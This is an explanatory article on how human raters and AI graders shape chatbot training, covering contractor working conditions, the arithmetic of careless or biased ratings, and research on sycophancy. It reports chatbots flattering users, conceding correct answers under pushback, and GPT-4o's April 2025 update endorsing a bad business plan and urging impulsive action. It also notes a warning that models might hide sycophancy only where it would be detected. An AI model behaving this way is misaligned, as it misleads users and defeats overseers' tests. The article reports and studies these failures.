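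Zhang and colleagues found that AI graders also consistently pick a winner even when people disagree about which answer is better. In one test, the graders unfairly marked down chatbots for refusing unsafe requests or for asking what an unclear request meant. A company that relied on such a grader would be training its chatbot to guess what unclear requests mean instead of asking.

An AI grader's rate of agreement with people is easy to overinterpret. If two people agree 73% of the time, a grader that has only learned to pick the majority's answer can agree with a single rater as much as 84% of the time, which makes it appear to understand people better than they understand one another. The overall rate also doesn't show whether the grader detected the disagreement on pairs that divide people.

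AI graders seem better suited to describing answers than to deciding which is best. Movva and colleagues used one to judge which of two answers was more informal or used more emojis, and Wojtowicz and colleagues used one to judge which film had more emotional depth. In both studies, people's choices determined how much each quality counted. People still have to check facts and safety. Apple tells its raters that they are needed because it is hard for an assistant to judge whether its own answer is accurate or harmless.

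## How do time, skill and incentives affect the feedback?

Raters need enough time and some knowledge of the subject to apply instructions as long as Apple's. Several contractors who rated Bard's answers told reporters they had too little of both. Since then, some raters at other companies have had a chatbot do their work, and at least one has tried to do the work badly on purpose.

### Employees and contractors

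Google's employees chose which of Bard's answers to rewrite and were supposed to keep to subjects they understood well. In return, Google offered a badge and, for ten of them, a conversation with Raghavan. Employees probably risked very little by doing this carelessly, since it wasn't their main job. Staff could also question Pichai and Jack Krawczyk, who led the Bard product, at a company meeting on March 2, 2023, according to Mollman (2023), citing a CNBC report.

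Contractors without special expertise judged Bard's answers on subjects from medication doses to state laws, according to *Google’s Bard A.I. chatbot is being trained by contractors* (Alba, 2023), a July 2023 Bloomberg investigation based on the contractors' written instructions and interviews with six of them. They worked for outside firms such as Appen and Accenture, some for as little as $14 an hour.

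The raters said Google had never contacted them directly about this work. Each task had a box for comments, but they didn't know where the answers came from or where their feedback went. One rater's task contained an answer that began "As of my knowledge cutoff in September 2021", a phrase associated with OpenAI's GPT-4. Google told Bloomberg that it had not trained Bard on data from ChatGPT.

In February 2023, the month Raghavan offered to hear from his ten best contributors, contractors who rated Google's search results and advertisements took a petition to the company's headquarters asking him to discuss their pay. By March, more than 850 raters had signed it and were still waiting for an answer, according to an NPR report carried by Michigan Public. In January, Appen had raised their hourly pay from a range of roughly $10 to $13 to between $14 and $14.50. After the petition, it extended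 their maximum week from 26 hours to 29, one hour short of the 30 at which Google's supplier standards provide for health care and sick leave.

Contractors don't have to be this isolated. The ones who worked on InstructGPT could ask OpenAI's researchers questions in a shared chat room.

### Three minutes to check an answer

Some deadlines in the Bard raters' instructions were as short as three minutes, and a rater would earn 70 cents for a task of that length. Reading two 300-word answers at 250 words a minute takes nearly two and a half minutes, which leaves about half a minute to look up a fact and decide.

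The instructions required raters to make sure that answers didn't contain "inaccurate, deceptive, or misleading information", but to judge this from what they already knew or a quick web search. The instructions on helpfulness included the line "You do not need to perform a rigorous fact check."

One example was an answer to "Who is Michael Jackson?" that gave the release date of his film *Moonwalker* as 1983 instead of 1988. According to the guidelines, the date was "verifiably incorrect", but the error was minor in an answer to that question. Alex Hanna, a former Google AI ethicist, objected that errors like this make a false answer look precise.

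The guideline is reasonable for a single reader, because someone who has to ask who Michael Jackson was doesn't need the date of one film. But Google used ratings to improve its models, and if a wrong date doesn't lower an answer's rating, the ratings don't favor the right one. Under Apple's 2025 rules, the same answer would be only "partially truthful", and the rater couldn't give it the top satisfaction score.

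Another example in the guidelines was about the evidence a rater could use to find the right dose of lisinopril, a drug for high blood pressure. A rater with no medical training could check the dose against a good web page, but probably could not judge whether it suits a patient with kidney disease, and certainly not in three minutes.

Google replied that some of the workers who worried about accuracy may have been training the model for tone, presentation or other qualities instead. It said it used a sliding scale to get more precise feedback, and that "such ratings don't directly impact the output of our models". It also said it had other ways of promoting accuracy.

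The first part of the reply is plausible, since companies do test those qualities separately. But a rater who doesn't know where the feedback goes can't know which quality a task is meant to measure. If Google treated a tone rating as a rating of the whole answer, a charming answer with a false date would benefit.

Whether ratings "directly" affect the output depends on what "directly" means. A single rating doesn't change an answer, but thousands together do, since otherwise there would be little reason to pay for them. Google may also have used some ratings only to measure the model, and those could still have influenced which version it released.

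Ed Stackhouse, an Appen rater, wrote to Congress in May 2023 that the speed of the reviews could make Bard "faulty" and "dangerous". He also told Bloomberg that an automated system flagged raters for taking too long, which Google disputed. In June Appen dismissed six raters, citing business conditions. They filed a complaint alleging that Appen had dismissed them because of their organising and Stackhouse's letter. Google called it a matter between the workers and Appen. The six had their jobs back before the end of the month, but other raters could easily have concluded that complaining about deadlines was risky.

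The Accenture workers who wrote answers for Bard were under pressure too. They might write a Shakespearean poem about dragons one day and debug a program the next, and their job was to submit as many answers as they could. Such a target is worse for written answers than for ratings in one respect, because supervised fine-tuning teaches the model to imitate the hurried text.

### From Bard to Gemini

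By 2025 some of Google's raters were better qualified. GlobalLogic, a subsidiary of Hitachi, employed about 1,400 people to rate and train Google's AI products, including Gemini. *The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union* (Fraizer, 2025) reports that general raters started at $16 an hour, while "super raters", who usually had a master's degree or a doctorate, earned $20 or more for the same kind of work. One super rater, Ricardo Levario, had worked in elementary schools for almost ten years. He often graded and rewrote the model's answers, and also drafted instructions.

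A doctorate in one subject doesn't qualify a rater to judge answers in others. GlobalLogic's raters could skip a task if they lacked "critical expertise (e.g. coding, math)" until December 2024, when they received new rules not to skip prompts that needed specialised knowledge. TechCrunch obtained both versions of the rules, and Android Authority quotes them. Techzine's *Google’s Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses* gives the example of a niche question about cardiology, which a rater with no scientific background could skip under the old rule but had to rate under the new one.

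The change has some merit, because a layperson can still see whether an answer is readable and addresses the question, and too many skips would leave the hardest subjects with hardly any ratings. But raters then need to record what they were able to judge, or a score for the readability of a cardiology answer could be mistaken for a judgment of its medical content.

Raters also found it harder to ask one another for help. In January 2025 Levario and other union members used GlobalLogic's internal channels to send about 1,800 colleagues a survey on pay and conditions. Two weeks later the company banned use of those channels during working hours, and soon afterwards it dismissed Levario. His union filed a complaint accusing GlobalLogic of prohibiting talk about wages and firing him for starting it (Eidelson, 2025, *Alphabet AI workers were illegally silenced about pay, complaint alleges*).

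Fraizer adds that content moderators, who train the model to filter out violent and hateful material, could no longer ask each other too many questions, although the company expected them to be right 97% of the time. GlobalLogic declined to comment to Fraizer. Google said that Hitachi employed the raters and was responsible for their working conditions, and that Google audits its suppliers against a code of conduct.

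The 97% target is very strict. If the company measured it over 100 items, a moderator who is right 95% of the time would miss it about three times in four. A sensible moderator would then try to guess which answer the checker has written down instead of judging which is best.

SOMO, a Dutch organisation that studies multinational companies, cites press reports from September 2025 that GlobalLogic had dismissed workers who were improving Gemini. When such workers leave, the project loses their experience, including whatever they had worked out about hard cases that no instruction covers.

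### Contractors who use a chatbot

Better pay doesn't guarantee attention either. OpenAI contractors read real ChatGPT conversations and rate the answers, partly to catch flattery and claims to be human. Some assignments reportedly pay more than $50 an hour, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work*. In September 2026, the news site 404 Media found that contractors on OpenAI projects had lost their jobs for using AI to do this kind of work.

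*People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) draws on interviews with three contractors and on internal documents, one of which indicated that the projects can include more than 10,000 people. One contractor said that colleagues used AI "all the time" and that it was the quickest way to get fired. Another admitted using it, saying "I just needed a little boost", and described feeling "no joy in the work".

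Two of the three worked for Mercor, a company that supplies contractors to AI developers. Mercor replied that its contracts strictly prohibit using language models on projects, that it invests heavily in detecting misuse, and that it removes anyone it confirms has broken this rule. OpenAI declined to comment on the dismissals, according to Slashdot's 2026 summary under the same title.

A fourth contractor, who had trained models for several AI companies, told Cox that they either chose answers at random or deliberately picked the worst one. They doubted this made much difference because hundreds of other people were also rating.

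This testimony comes from four anonymous people, so it can't show how common either habit is. There are internal documents about an earlier case, Scale AI's "Bulba Experts", a programme to train Google's models ("Bulba" was Scale AI's name for Bard). The magazine *Inc.* obtained the documents, and Futurism's summary of its report says they describe "spam" from contributors between March 2023 and April 2024, including gibberish, wrong information and text generated by GPT.

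Scale told *Inc.* that the story was full of inaccuracies and that the company's safeguards removed spam before anything reached customers. The blog post *AI Management* (2025) quotes this reply along with a former contributor who said the programme had no authentication at first. Both may be right, since a company can admit unqualified people and still catch much of what they write. The quoted reply gives no figure for how much Scale caught.

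### What careless ratings do to the model

The contractor who chose at random was right that one such person hardly matters. Suppose 80% of attentive raters prefer answer A to answer B, and then a fifth of all ratings become random. Random raters choose A half the time, so the share of ratings for A is

0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 50% = 74%

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap between the two answers' rewards is the logarithm of the odds, so it falls from ln(80 ÷ 20), or 1.39, to ln(74 ÷ 26), or 1.05. The reward model still ranks A first. If the chatbot initially gives each answer half the time, and β is 0.5 as in the *Casablanca* example, training raises A to 89% of answers instead of 94%.

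Random ratings do more damage when attentive raters nearly all agree. If 99% of attentive raters prefer a safe answer to a dangerous one, making a fifth of the ratings random cuts the safe answer's share to 89.2% and the gap from 4.60 to 2.11. If both answers again start out equally likely, perfect training would leave the chatbot giving the dangerous answer about 1 time in 9,800 without the random ratings and 1 in 69 with them. Engineers could weaken the penalty to compensate, but no single setting would restore the original results for both pairs, because random ratings shrink a large gap proportionally more than a small one.

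More ratings help identify the preferred answer. When a fifth of the ratings are random, a majority of three raters picks A 83% of the time, and a majority of nine picks it 94%. Companies seldom pay nine people to judge one pair, so they rely on the reward model to average over many similar pairs. On an unusual subject there may be only a handful of similar pairs, so a few random ratings could determine which answer the reward model favors.

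Errors in the same direction don't cancel:

| Who supplies the other fifth of the ratings | Ratings for A | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|
| Attentive raters like the rest | 80% | 1.39 |
| Raters who choose at random | 74% | 1.05 |
| Raters who always choose B | 64% | 0.58 |

The training data would look the same under several explanations of the last row. The raters might be saboteurs, or they might be honest people with three minutes each to choose between A, which is accurate, and B, which is false but better written. They might also be contractors who all pasted both answers into the same chatbot, which picked B.

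Once more than 37.5% of ratings come from such people, B gets more of the ratings than A. If half do, A gets 40% of the ratings and its reward is 0.41 lower than B's. Hiring another 1,000 raters under the same conditions would make the result more precise but wouldn't correct it. A deadline that applies to every rater is therefore more dangerous than one bored contractor who means harm, even though the person who set the deadline means none.

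The same calculation applies to the rule against skipping. If one rater in ten knows enough cardiology to judge a question, and 90% of those raters prefer the correct answer, the gap is 2.20 when the others skip. If the others guess instead, the correct answer gets 54% of the ratings and the gap falls to 0.16. The gap can turn negative if they lean even slightly towards the more confident answer and that answer is wrong.

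Careless use of AI also affects rewrites. A company pays for a rewrite to get text that its model wouldn't have produced, but a contractor who uses a chatbot delivers text written by a chatbot instead. IBTimes Australia cites research in *Nature* that found indiscriminate training on model-generated text can remove information present in the original data, but notes that Cox's report doesn't prove this has happened to OpenAI's models.

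### Checking the raters

The simplest check on a rater's attention is to show them the same pair of answers twice, some time apart and with the order reversed. A rater who chooses at random will pick the same answer only about half the time. This check won't detect a bias such as always picking the longer answer, because a rater with that bias will be perfectly consistent.

A company can also mix in unmarked test pairs for which it already knows the better answer. With ten of these and a pass mark of eight, a rater who chooses at random passes about 5% of the time, and a rater who is right nine times in ten passes 93% of the time. The check therefore removes most random raters, along with a few good ones. It works less well on saboteurs if they can recognise the test pairs, and a contractor who uses a chatbot will pass whenever the chatbot can pick the better answers.

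A company can also test contractors before hiring them. The InstructGPT contractors who had passed OpenAI's screening test agreed with one another slightly less often than the group who hadn't taken it, so there is no sign that the test made ratings more consistent. It may have improved the ratings in ways that agreement doesn't measure.

Human reviewers can notice signs of AI use that a score can't capture. On the OpenAI projects, they look for repeated words, heavy use of dashes and work finished suspiciously fast. The document that Cox obtained forbids them from using AI-detection software, which it calls unreliable, or using AI themselves, even for translation or grammar. They must judge the overall pattern rather than a single clue, and they may not tell a contractor why they suspect AI, because that would make AI use easier to hide.

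IBTimes Australia and Cox both repeat one contractor's remark that "tons" of people have been caught using AI, but neither gives a rate of misses or false accusations. Many of the accused could be innocent. If 100 out of 1,000 contractors use AI, and reviewers catch 80 of them but also suspect 5% of the other 900, then 45 of the 125 suspects are innocent. Since reviewers can't explain their suspicions, an innocent contractor would struggle to answer them. *Uber & Google AI training contractors tell of long hours* (Bitter, June 2026) reported complaints about opaque dismissals elsewhere in the industry.

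To find a bias that all the raters share, a company needs judgements made under different conditions. It could give a sample of the pairs to specialists with no deadline and see where their choices differ from the contractors'. It could then use the disputed pairs as known-answer tests, particularly those in which the false answer is better written. But the specialists would need different guidelines as well as more time. If they also had to treat the wrong date for *Moonwalker* as minor, the answer key would contain the same fault as the ratings.

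## What happens when raters correct a chatbot's tone?

A rater who can't judge whether a drug dose is safe can still tell in seconds that an answer is too effusive. Tone also shows in nearly every answer. A chatbot that opens with "What a fantastic question!" may do so whether the question is about tax, cooking or grief, in which case almost every rating gives the company some information about the habit.

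Corrections to tone also carry over to new subjects more easily than corrections of fact. A rewrite that drops the opening compliment is a usable example for any question, whereas correcting the name of a telescope doesn't help the model name the right bridge. In the DITTO experiment by Shaikh and colleagues, a model learned enough of a person's style from four emails to use it in new ones. The examples have to be consistent, though. If half the rewrites drop the compliment and half keep it, supervised fine-tuning reaches its lowest loss when the model includes it about half the time.

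But a mistaken preference spreads just as easily. Raters who favor slightly too much warmth can make the model's answers slightly too warm, even on questions none of them saw.

### Project Lily

OpenAI contractors read and rate real ChatGPT conversations under the internal name Project Lily. Cox (2026) saw instruction guides, Slack channels, the rating system and some of the users' prompts, and reports in *Inside ‘Project Lily’* that hundreds of contractors do this work.

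The rater first reads what the user wrote, which may be a whole conversation, and summarises what the user wanted. The rater then scores several answers and criticises them in writing. The scale runs from one to seven, according to IBTimes Australia's *Inside Project Lily*.

Writing the summary makes the rater decide what the user wants before judging an answer's tone. This helps because a joke that suits a birthday message is wrong for a question about a biopsy. The guide asks for a style that is "clear, natural and appropriately warm", and raters can't judge how much warmth is appropriate without knowing what the user wanted. Some tasks also include a summary of the user's earlier conversations, sometimes with their location. That may help a rater choose the right tone, but it also shows a stranger private details. OpenAI uses a filter to remove personal information but acknowledges that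 it misses some.

Raters look for sycophancy, meaning agreement or flattery at the expense of accuracy or candour. According to Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses*, raters also look for a patronising tone, too many emojis and "AI-speak", the stock phrasing typical of chatbots.

ChatGPT may not claim human experience, and a similar rule applied to Bard. ChatGPT may write "I found some information", but not "as a chef, I like to..." or "I know what that's like". These examples make the rule easier to apply than Google's reported wording did. Raters can tell the acceptable phrases from the unacceptable ones without having a view on whether a machine could be conscious.

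Tom's Hardware adds that the raters flag only obvious factual mistakes, and infers that other teams check accuracy. But the guide Cox quotes calls for accurate help, so the work may not be divided so strictly. If it is, OpenAI has to combine Lily's scores with another team's fact-checking before training on them.

One contractor complained that the guidelines change often and sometimes contradict each other. This is a problem for tone because much of the benefit depends on consistency. If the rule on emojis changes mid-month, raters start penalising what they used to reward. The company would have to record which version of the rules each rater followed, and discard or adjust the older scores.

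The Insider's *OpenAI платит людям-подрядчикам за чтение личных переписок пользователей с ChatGPT* points out that the leaked material doesn't identify the model OpenAI is training this way. Outsiders therefore can't compare versions of ChatGPT from before and after Lily.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had a particular reason to pay people to look for flattery. In April 2025, an update made GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, so sycophantic that the company withdrew the update within days. Cox notes lawsuits alleging that the model's sycophancy contributed to several suicides.

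The fullest account is OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). By that spring the company had released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, all focused on personality and helpfulness. In the reinforcement learning for each update, it used separate rewards together for whether an answer was correct, whether it was safe, whether users liked it, and whether it followed the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave.

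The April update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used its memory of earlier conversations and gave it fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone, but the company believes that together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A new reward doesn't need much weight to do this. Suppose the main reward scores a candid answer 1 point above a flattering one, and the thumbs score the flattering one 2 points above the candid one. Both answers start out equally likely, and β is 0.5, as in the *Casablanca* example:

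| Weight of main reward | Weight of thumbs | Combined advantage of the candid answer | Candid answers after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 1.0 | 88% |
| 70% | 30% | 0.1 | 55% |
| 60% | 40% | −0.2 | 40% |

These numbers are invented, and OpenAI hasn't published its own. It called its explanation an early assessment and released no experiment that removed only the thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback.

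In testing, the update generally scored well on OpenAI's standard sets of test questions. Users also seemed to like it in an A/B test, in which a small number of people get the new model and the company compares their behaviour with everyone else's. OpenAI also has experienced staff talk to each new model, which it calls a "vibe check", and some of these testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were more worried about a change in tone and style than about sycophancy. Nobody had told them to look for sycophancy, although the company had been discussing that risk for some time, and none of the tests required for a release measured it.

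The A/B test was badly suited to detecting sycophancy because it measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between answers and how much people used the product. A model trained to earn thumbs up will probably earn more of them, whether its answers have improved or only become more flattering. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophantic answers as ones that look better without being better because they exploit quirks in the people judging them.

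Despite a few experts' unease, OpenAI relied on the good numbers and began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24. It finished the next day.

Besides flattering people, the new model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. In *7 posts tagged “sycophancy”*, the programmer Willison reproduces the model's answer to a user who proposed selling excrement on a stick as a novelty gift. It called the idea "absolutely brilliant" and praised the user's "incredible instinct" for the absurd. The user said it also recommended investing $30,000.

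By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. The new instructions told the model to avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". The old ones had included "Try to match the user's vibe", and several people blamed that line for the problem. OpenAI later said it wasn't the cause, according to Willison, and other observers reported that the line had been in the prompt long before the problem appeared.

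OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first explanation, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Someone told that their business plan is genius may press thumbs up immediately and lose their money six months later, but the rating records only their initial approval. OpenAI promised to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction but didn't explain how it would measure it.

The users who gave thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings were rating compliments addressed to themselves. Lily's arrangement has an advantage here because a contractor who reads a stranger's business plan has no stake in hearing that it is brilliant, though a contractor can still mistake flattery for good manners.

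In its second post, on May 2, OpenAI said it would treat problems with personality, reliability and deception as reasons to block a launch, even if it could not measure them precisely and the A/B tests looked good. It would also add tests for sycophancy to the release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle, and it promised to publish more about such updates, including their known limitations.

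The testers' doubts would now count for more, but a model can also learn to pass a test for sycophancy while still being sycophantic. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Goldman (2025) that a company that trains a model not to be sycophantic "might instead teach it 'don't be sycophantic when it'll be obvious'". If raters caught only crude praise, the model would stop calling a bad plan "absolutely brilliant" but would still endorse it in measured, well-argued terms.

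### Do raters reward agreement?

Earlier research had already suggested that human feedback could cause this. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues tested five chatbots from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, all trained with human feedback. The chatbots praised an argument or poem more if the user claimed to like it or to have written it. When a user responded to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", the chatbots often conceded, and Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, one model's accuracy fell by as much as 27%. If a user misattributed a John Donne poem to Sylvia Plath, the chatbots would also discuss it as Plath's, although they could name the right poet when asked.

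To see whether raters had encouraged this, the researchers took 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, the Anthropic collection, and had GPT-4 judge how the two answers in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and whether an answer matched the user's beliefs. They then fitted a formula much like Bradley-Terry:

chance that the rater prefers A = σ(sum of weight × difference, over all the features)

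The difference is 1 if A has more of a feature, −1 if B has more, and 0 if they have the same amount. The fitted weights estimate how much each feature matters when the others are equal. On comparisons not used in the fitting, the formula predicted the rater's choice 71.3% of the time, about as well as a 52-billion-parameter reward model.

Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of a win, though not always the best. Truthfulness also helped. No single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about six percentage points.

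Training can enlarge a rater preference that is only six points above an even split. If raters prefer the agreeable answer 56% of the time, the gap in reward is ln(56 ÷ 44), or 0.24. Starting from equal shares, a β (the penalty for moving away from the original model) of 0.5 raises agreeable answers to 62%, and a β of 0.1 raises them to 92%. In practice, other features of the answers also affect the reward and can offset this effect. As Sharma and colleagues selected answers more strongly with the reward model for Claude 2, some kinds of sycophancy increased and others decreased.

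Their analysis also treats all agreement alike, even though a chatbot should agree with a user who is right. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) separated appropriate from inappropriate agreement in a study at Meta, *From Preference Data to Personalization*. They had a language model judge whether the user's claim was sound, then place each answer on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. The model's judgments of inappropriate agreement matched the majority of human judges on 92% of 299 test answers.

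They applied this to three collections of ratings, including HH-RLHF again. The gap in the table is the share of pairs in which the preferred answer was the more agreeable one, minus the share in which it was less agreeable:

| Collection | More agreeable answer preferred | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable answer preferred | Gap | Gap when the user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim |
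|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | −2.3 |

Raters lean towards answers that agree with the user, but only weakly, and often when the user was right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that this undermines the simple explanation that models learn to flatter because people prefer flattery.

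The last column is less reassuring. Voters on Chatbot Arena (since renamed LMArena) judge answers to their own questions. When they made an unsound claim about morals or other people, they favoured the answer that went along with it by 23 points. HH-RLHF's paid workers, who only imagined themselves as the user, had a much weaker preference for such answers, and Community Alignment's paid workers slightly preferred answers that challenged the claim. The three groups also saw different questions and answers, so their roles may not explain the whole difference. Still, the pattern is consistent with what happened when OpenAI began to train on its users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

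A company can sort its ratings by whether the user was right, and give less weight to those in which raters rewarded agreement with a mistake. Some risk remains even when most of the agreement is deserved. If the user is right in nine pairs out of ten, the reward model may learn to score agreement highly in general, including in the tenth pair, where the user is wrong.

### Training a chatbot to be warmer

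Most companies want their chatbots to be warm. OpenAI meant one update to *GPT-4o* to make the model's personality more intuitive, but the update also made it flatter users. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim et al., 2025) reports an experiment that bears on whether a company can make a chatbot warm without making it flatter users.

The researchers used instructions for rewriting ordinary answers in a warmer style. The rewriter had to express empathy, offer reassurance, use "we" and contractions, and write as if to a trusted friend. The rewriter also had to leave all facts, code and quotations unchanged, avoid emojis and new formatting, and add little to the answer's length. A company might give similar instructions to raters whose only job is to correct tone.

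Models trained to be warm in this way became less accurate and more sycophantic. This is worrying because the rewrites were meant to keep the facts unchanged, so a reviewer who checked each one for errors could have approved them all.

This may have happened because the model had already learned from human writing that people who console each other also soften bad news and let mistakes pass. Training it to be more consoling could then make it do those things more often too. The instructions may also have contributed, because they told the rewriter to validate the user's feelings. A rewriter trying to validate a feeling with "It makes sense that you feel cheated" could slip into the similar "You were cheated," which endorses an accusation the chatbot can't check.

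Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a smaller effect with AI graders. They searched a list of 3,602 values for 20 that seemed likely to make a grader favour sycophantic answers, and found admirable ones such as empathy, supportiveness and social harmony. They then trained a small Llama model with graders that either emphasised or played down selected values from the list. After 1,000 steps, the models whose graders emphasised those values agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often than the others. Values picked at random had effects in both directions, so the finding doesn't apply to every well-meaning value a company writes into its rules.

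Raters could weaken the link between warmth and agreement by writing warm answers that disagree with the user, such as "I'm sorry, that sounds like a miserable week, but the contract does let your landlord do this." Without such answers, the training data might show warmth only together with agreement. The company would also need to retest accuracy after changing the tone, including on subjects the rewrites didn't cover.

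### Length, lists and bold type

Raters also tend to favour longer answers, and in the LMArena votes that Movva and colleagues analysed, they favoured headings, lists and bold type as well. Hurried raters have good reason to like both length and formatting, because a long answer looks thorough and a list is easy to skim.

One way to correct this is to hold length and formatting constant. In the warmth experiment, the rewriter was not allowed to add either. A company can do the same with comparisons by pairing answers of similar length and layout, so that raters have to choose on other grounds. Another way is to instruct raters to penalize verbosity, as Apple does with its concision score.

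A company that already has the ratings can adjust them for length by adding it to the formula as another feature. Suppose that, among pairs of equally good answers, raters choose the longer one 65% of the time. Length alone then gives an answer an advantage of ln(65 ÷ 35), or 0.62. If a particular long answer beats a short one 60% of the time, its total advantage is ln(60 ÷ 40), or 0.41. Subtracting 0.62 leaves −0.21, which means raters would choose the long answer about 45% of the time if length had no effect, so the short answer was slightly better even though most raters voted against it.

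The difficulty is that somebody has to judge whether answers are "equally good". A recipe with all its steps is longer than one with a step missing, and raters are right to prefer it. If the complete recipes in the data are usually the longer ones, the adjustment will discount part of their quality as if it were padding.

Stock phrases are harder to catch. A rater who sees "Great question!" once may find it friendly and slightly prefer the answer. By the arithmetic above, a 56% preference can raise a phrase's frequency from half of all answers to nine in ten. The phrase becomes irritating only at that point, and only to someone who reads many answers in a row. Lily's raters know which phrases to look for, presumably because people had already grown tired of them. To catch the next one early, a company could show raters 20 answers to different questions at once and ask what they have in common.

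### How often chatbots flatter people now

Recent models flatter less than those of 2023, but how much they flatter depends on the subject. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) sampled a million conversations from March and April of that year. After repeat users were removed, about 38,000 of the conversations were requests for personal guidance, such as whether to take a job. A second model then judged whether Claude had been sycophantic by checking whether it was willing to push back, kept its position when challenged, praised ideas in proportion to their merit and spoke frankly.

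Claude was sycophantic in 9% of these conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. In relationship conversations, it often agreed that the other person was wrong after hearing only the user's side. In some, it helped users read romantic interest into ordinary friendliness because they asked it to.

The spirituality figure depends partly on definition. ThePrint reports that when users ask for a tarot or astrological reading, Claude sometimes plays a fortune teller and predicts what they would like to hear. Someone who wants a fortune teller may not consider this a fault.

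Anthropic worked on relationships first because they account for more cases. Relationships made up 12% of the guidance conversations, or about 4,500, and a quarter of those is over 1,100 cases. Spirituality made up less than 5% of the conversations, so even at a rate of 38% it would have produced at most about 700 cases.

Users also pushed back more in conversations about relationships, doing so in 21% of them compared with an average of 15% in other areas. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations with pushback and 9% of those without. Anthropic suspects this is because it trains Claude to be helpful and empathetic, which is close to what the warmth experiment found.

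Human raters had only a small part in the correction. Anthropic identified the ways users push back, built artificial conversations around them, and had Claude write two answers to each. Another copy of Claude graded the answers against Anthropic's written principles. To test the result, Anthropic took real conversations in which earlier models had been sycophantic, which users had shared by pressing thumbs up or down. It had the new models continue these conversations as if they had written the sycophantic answers themselves. This is a demanding test because a model tends to stay consistent with what it has already written.

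Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic roughly half as often as Opus 4.6 in conversations about relationships, and it also improved on other subjects. Anthropic doesn't claim that the new training caused the improvement, since much else changed between the models. The graders were also Claude models, so they may share some of the blind spots they were meant to detect, although staff checked a small sample by hand.

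The flattery may return when the chatbot knows a lot about the user. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models the same messages with and without a profile of the person writing. Putting a matching profile directly before the message increased inappropriate agreement by almost seven percentage points. OpenAI had also seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. A rater who sees a single question and answer without the user's history would be judging the model when it is less prone to flattery. Lily's summaries of users' past conversations may therefore be more useful for catching flattery than they first appear.

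### How human should it sound?

Developers who remove false claims and flattery from a chatbot's answers must still decide how much it should sound like a person. According to The Decoder, OpenAI wants ChatGPT to seem approachable without seeming to have an existence of its own. OpenAI lets the model use words such as "think" and "remember" as metaphors because people without technical knowledge understand them more easily than a description of what the program does.

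A friendly manner also helps some people. Joanne Jang, then OpenAI's head of model behaviour, wrote that some users now experience ChatGPT as a "someone", according to Marketing AI Institute's summary of her essay. Its steady, uncritical replies can comfort people who are lonely or under stress. A chatbot that answered every sad message impersonally would not provide that comfort, and might also discourage people from asking for help.

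Critics answer that the comfort depends on a false impression. In *Emotional Plausibility vs. Emotional Truth*, Bhat and Long use the term "affective misinformation" for systems that seem to understand people but don't. Among the causes they list are an affirming tone, simulated typing and the recall of earlier conversations. On this view, a rule like Lily's, which forbids "I know what that's like", doesn't go far enough. A chatbot can give the same impression without claiming anything, by remembering the name of someone's late husband and asking how the week has been.

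The impression seems to be spreading. Fortune (2025) reported on a study that asked people for metaphors for AI. During the study, human or godlike metaphors, such as "friend", "teacher" and "god", rose by 34%, while "computer" and "search engine" became less common. People may choose such words without believing them, and better technology, as well as tone, could explain some of the change.

Another objection concerns the company's motives. Grosser, in *New Paper on ChatGPT’s “Praise/Prompt Envelope” and How It Keeps You Talking*, argues that ChatGPT surrounds its answers with praise and suggestions designed to prolong the conversation. OpenAI described the flattery of April 2025 as unintended, which suggests that such a pattern can arise without anyone designing it. If a company counts heavier use as a sign of a better model, as OpenAI did in its A/B tests, it will tend to keep the version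 people find hardest to stop using.

Much of this dispute depends on what happens to users after they close the chat, and ratings of answers don't record that. A lonely person, for example, might call a friend or stop calling friends. Anthropic acknowledges that transcripts can't show how people acted on Claude's guidance and proposes interviewing those people later.

OpenAI responded in 2025 by offering a choice of personalities, saying that one default couldn't suit 500 million weekly users. This allows for different tastes, and raters don't have to agree on how warm a chatbot should be. But someone who picks the friendliest setting is choosing a tone, and may not know that training a chatbot to be friendlier can also make its answers less accurate.

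## What is a neutral answer, and can raters produce one?

Google wanted Bard to have an "unopinionated, neutral tone", but people who write and test such rules use the word "neutral" in at least four ways. They may call an answer neutral if it states no opinion, if it presents each side of a dispute fairly, if the chatbot would do equally good work for a user who asked for the opposite, or if readers on the left and the right both see it as unslanted.

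A rater can look for opinions and unfair omissions by reading one answer, but needs two answers to check whether the chatbot treats mirrored requests alike. A company has to ask people with different politics to find out how an answer looks to them.

### A disputed question and a settled one

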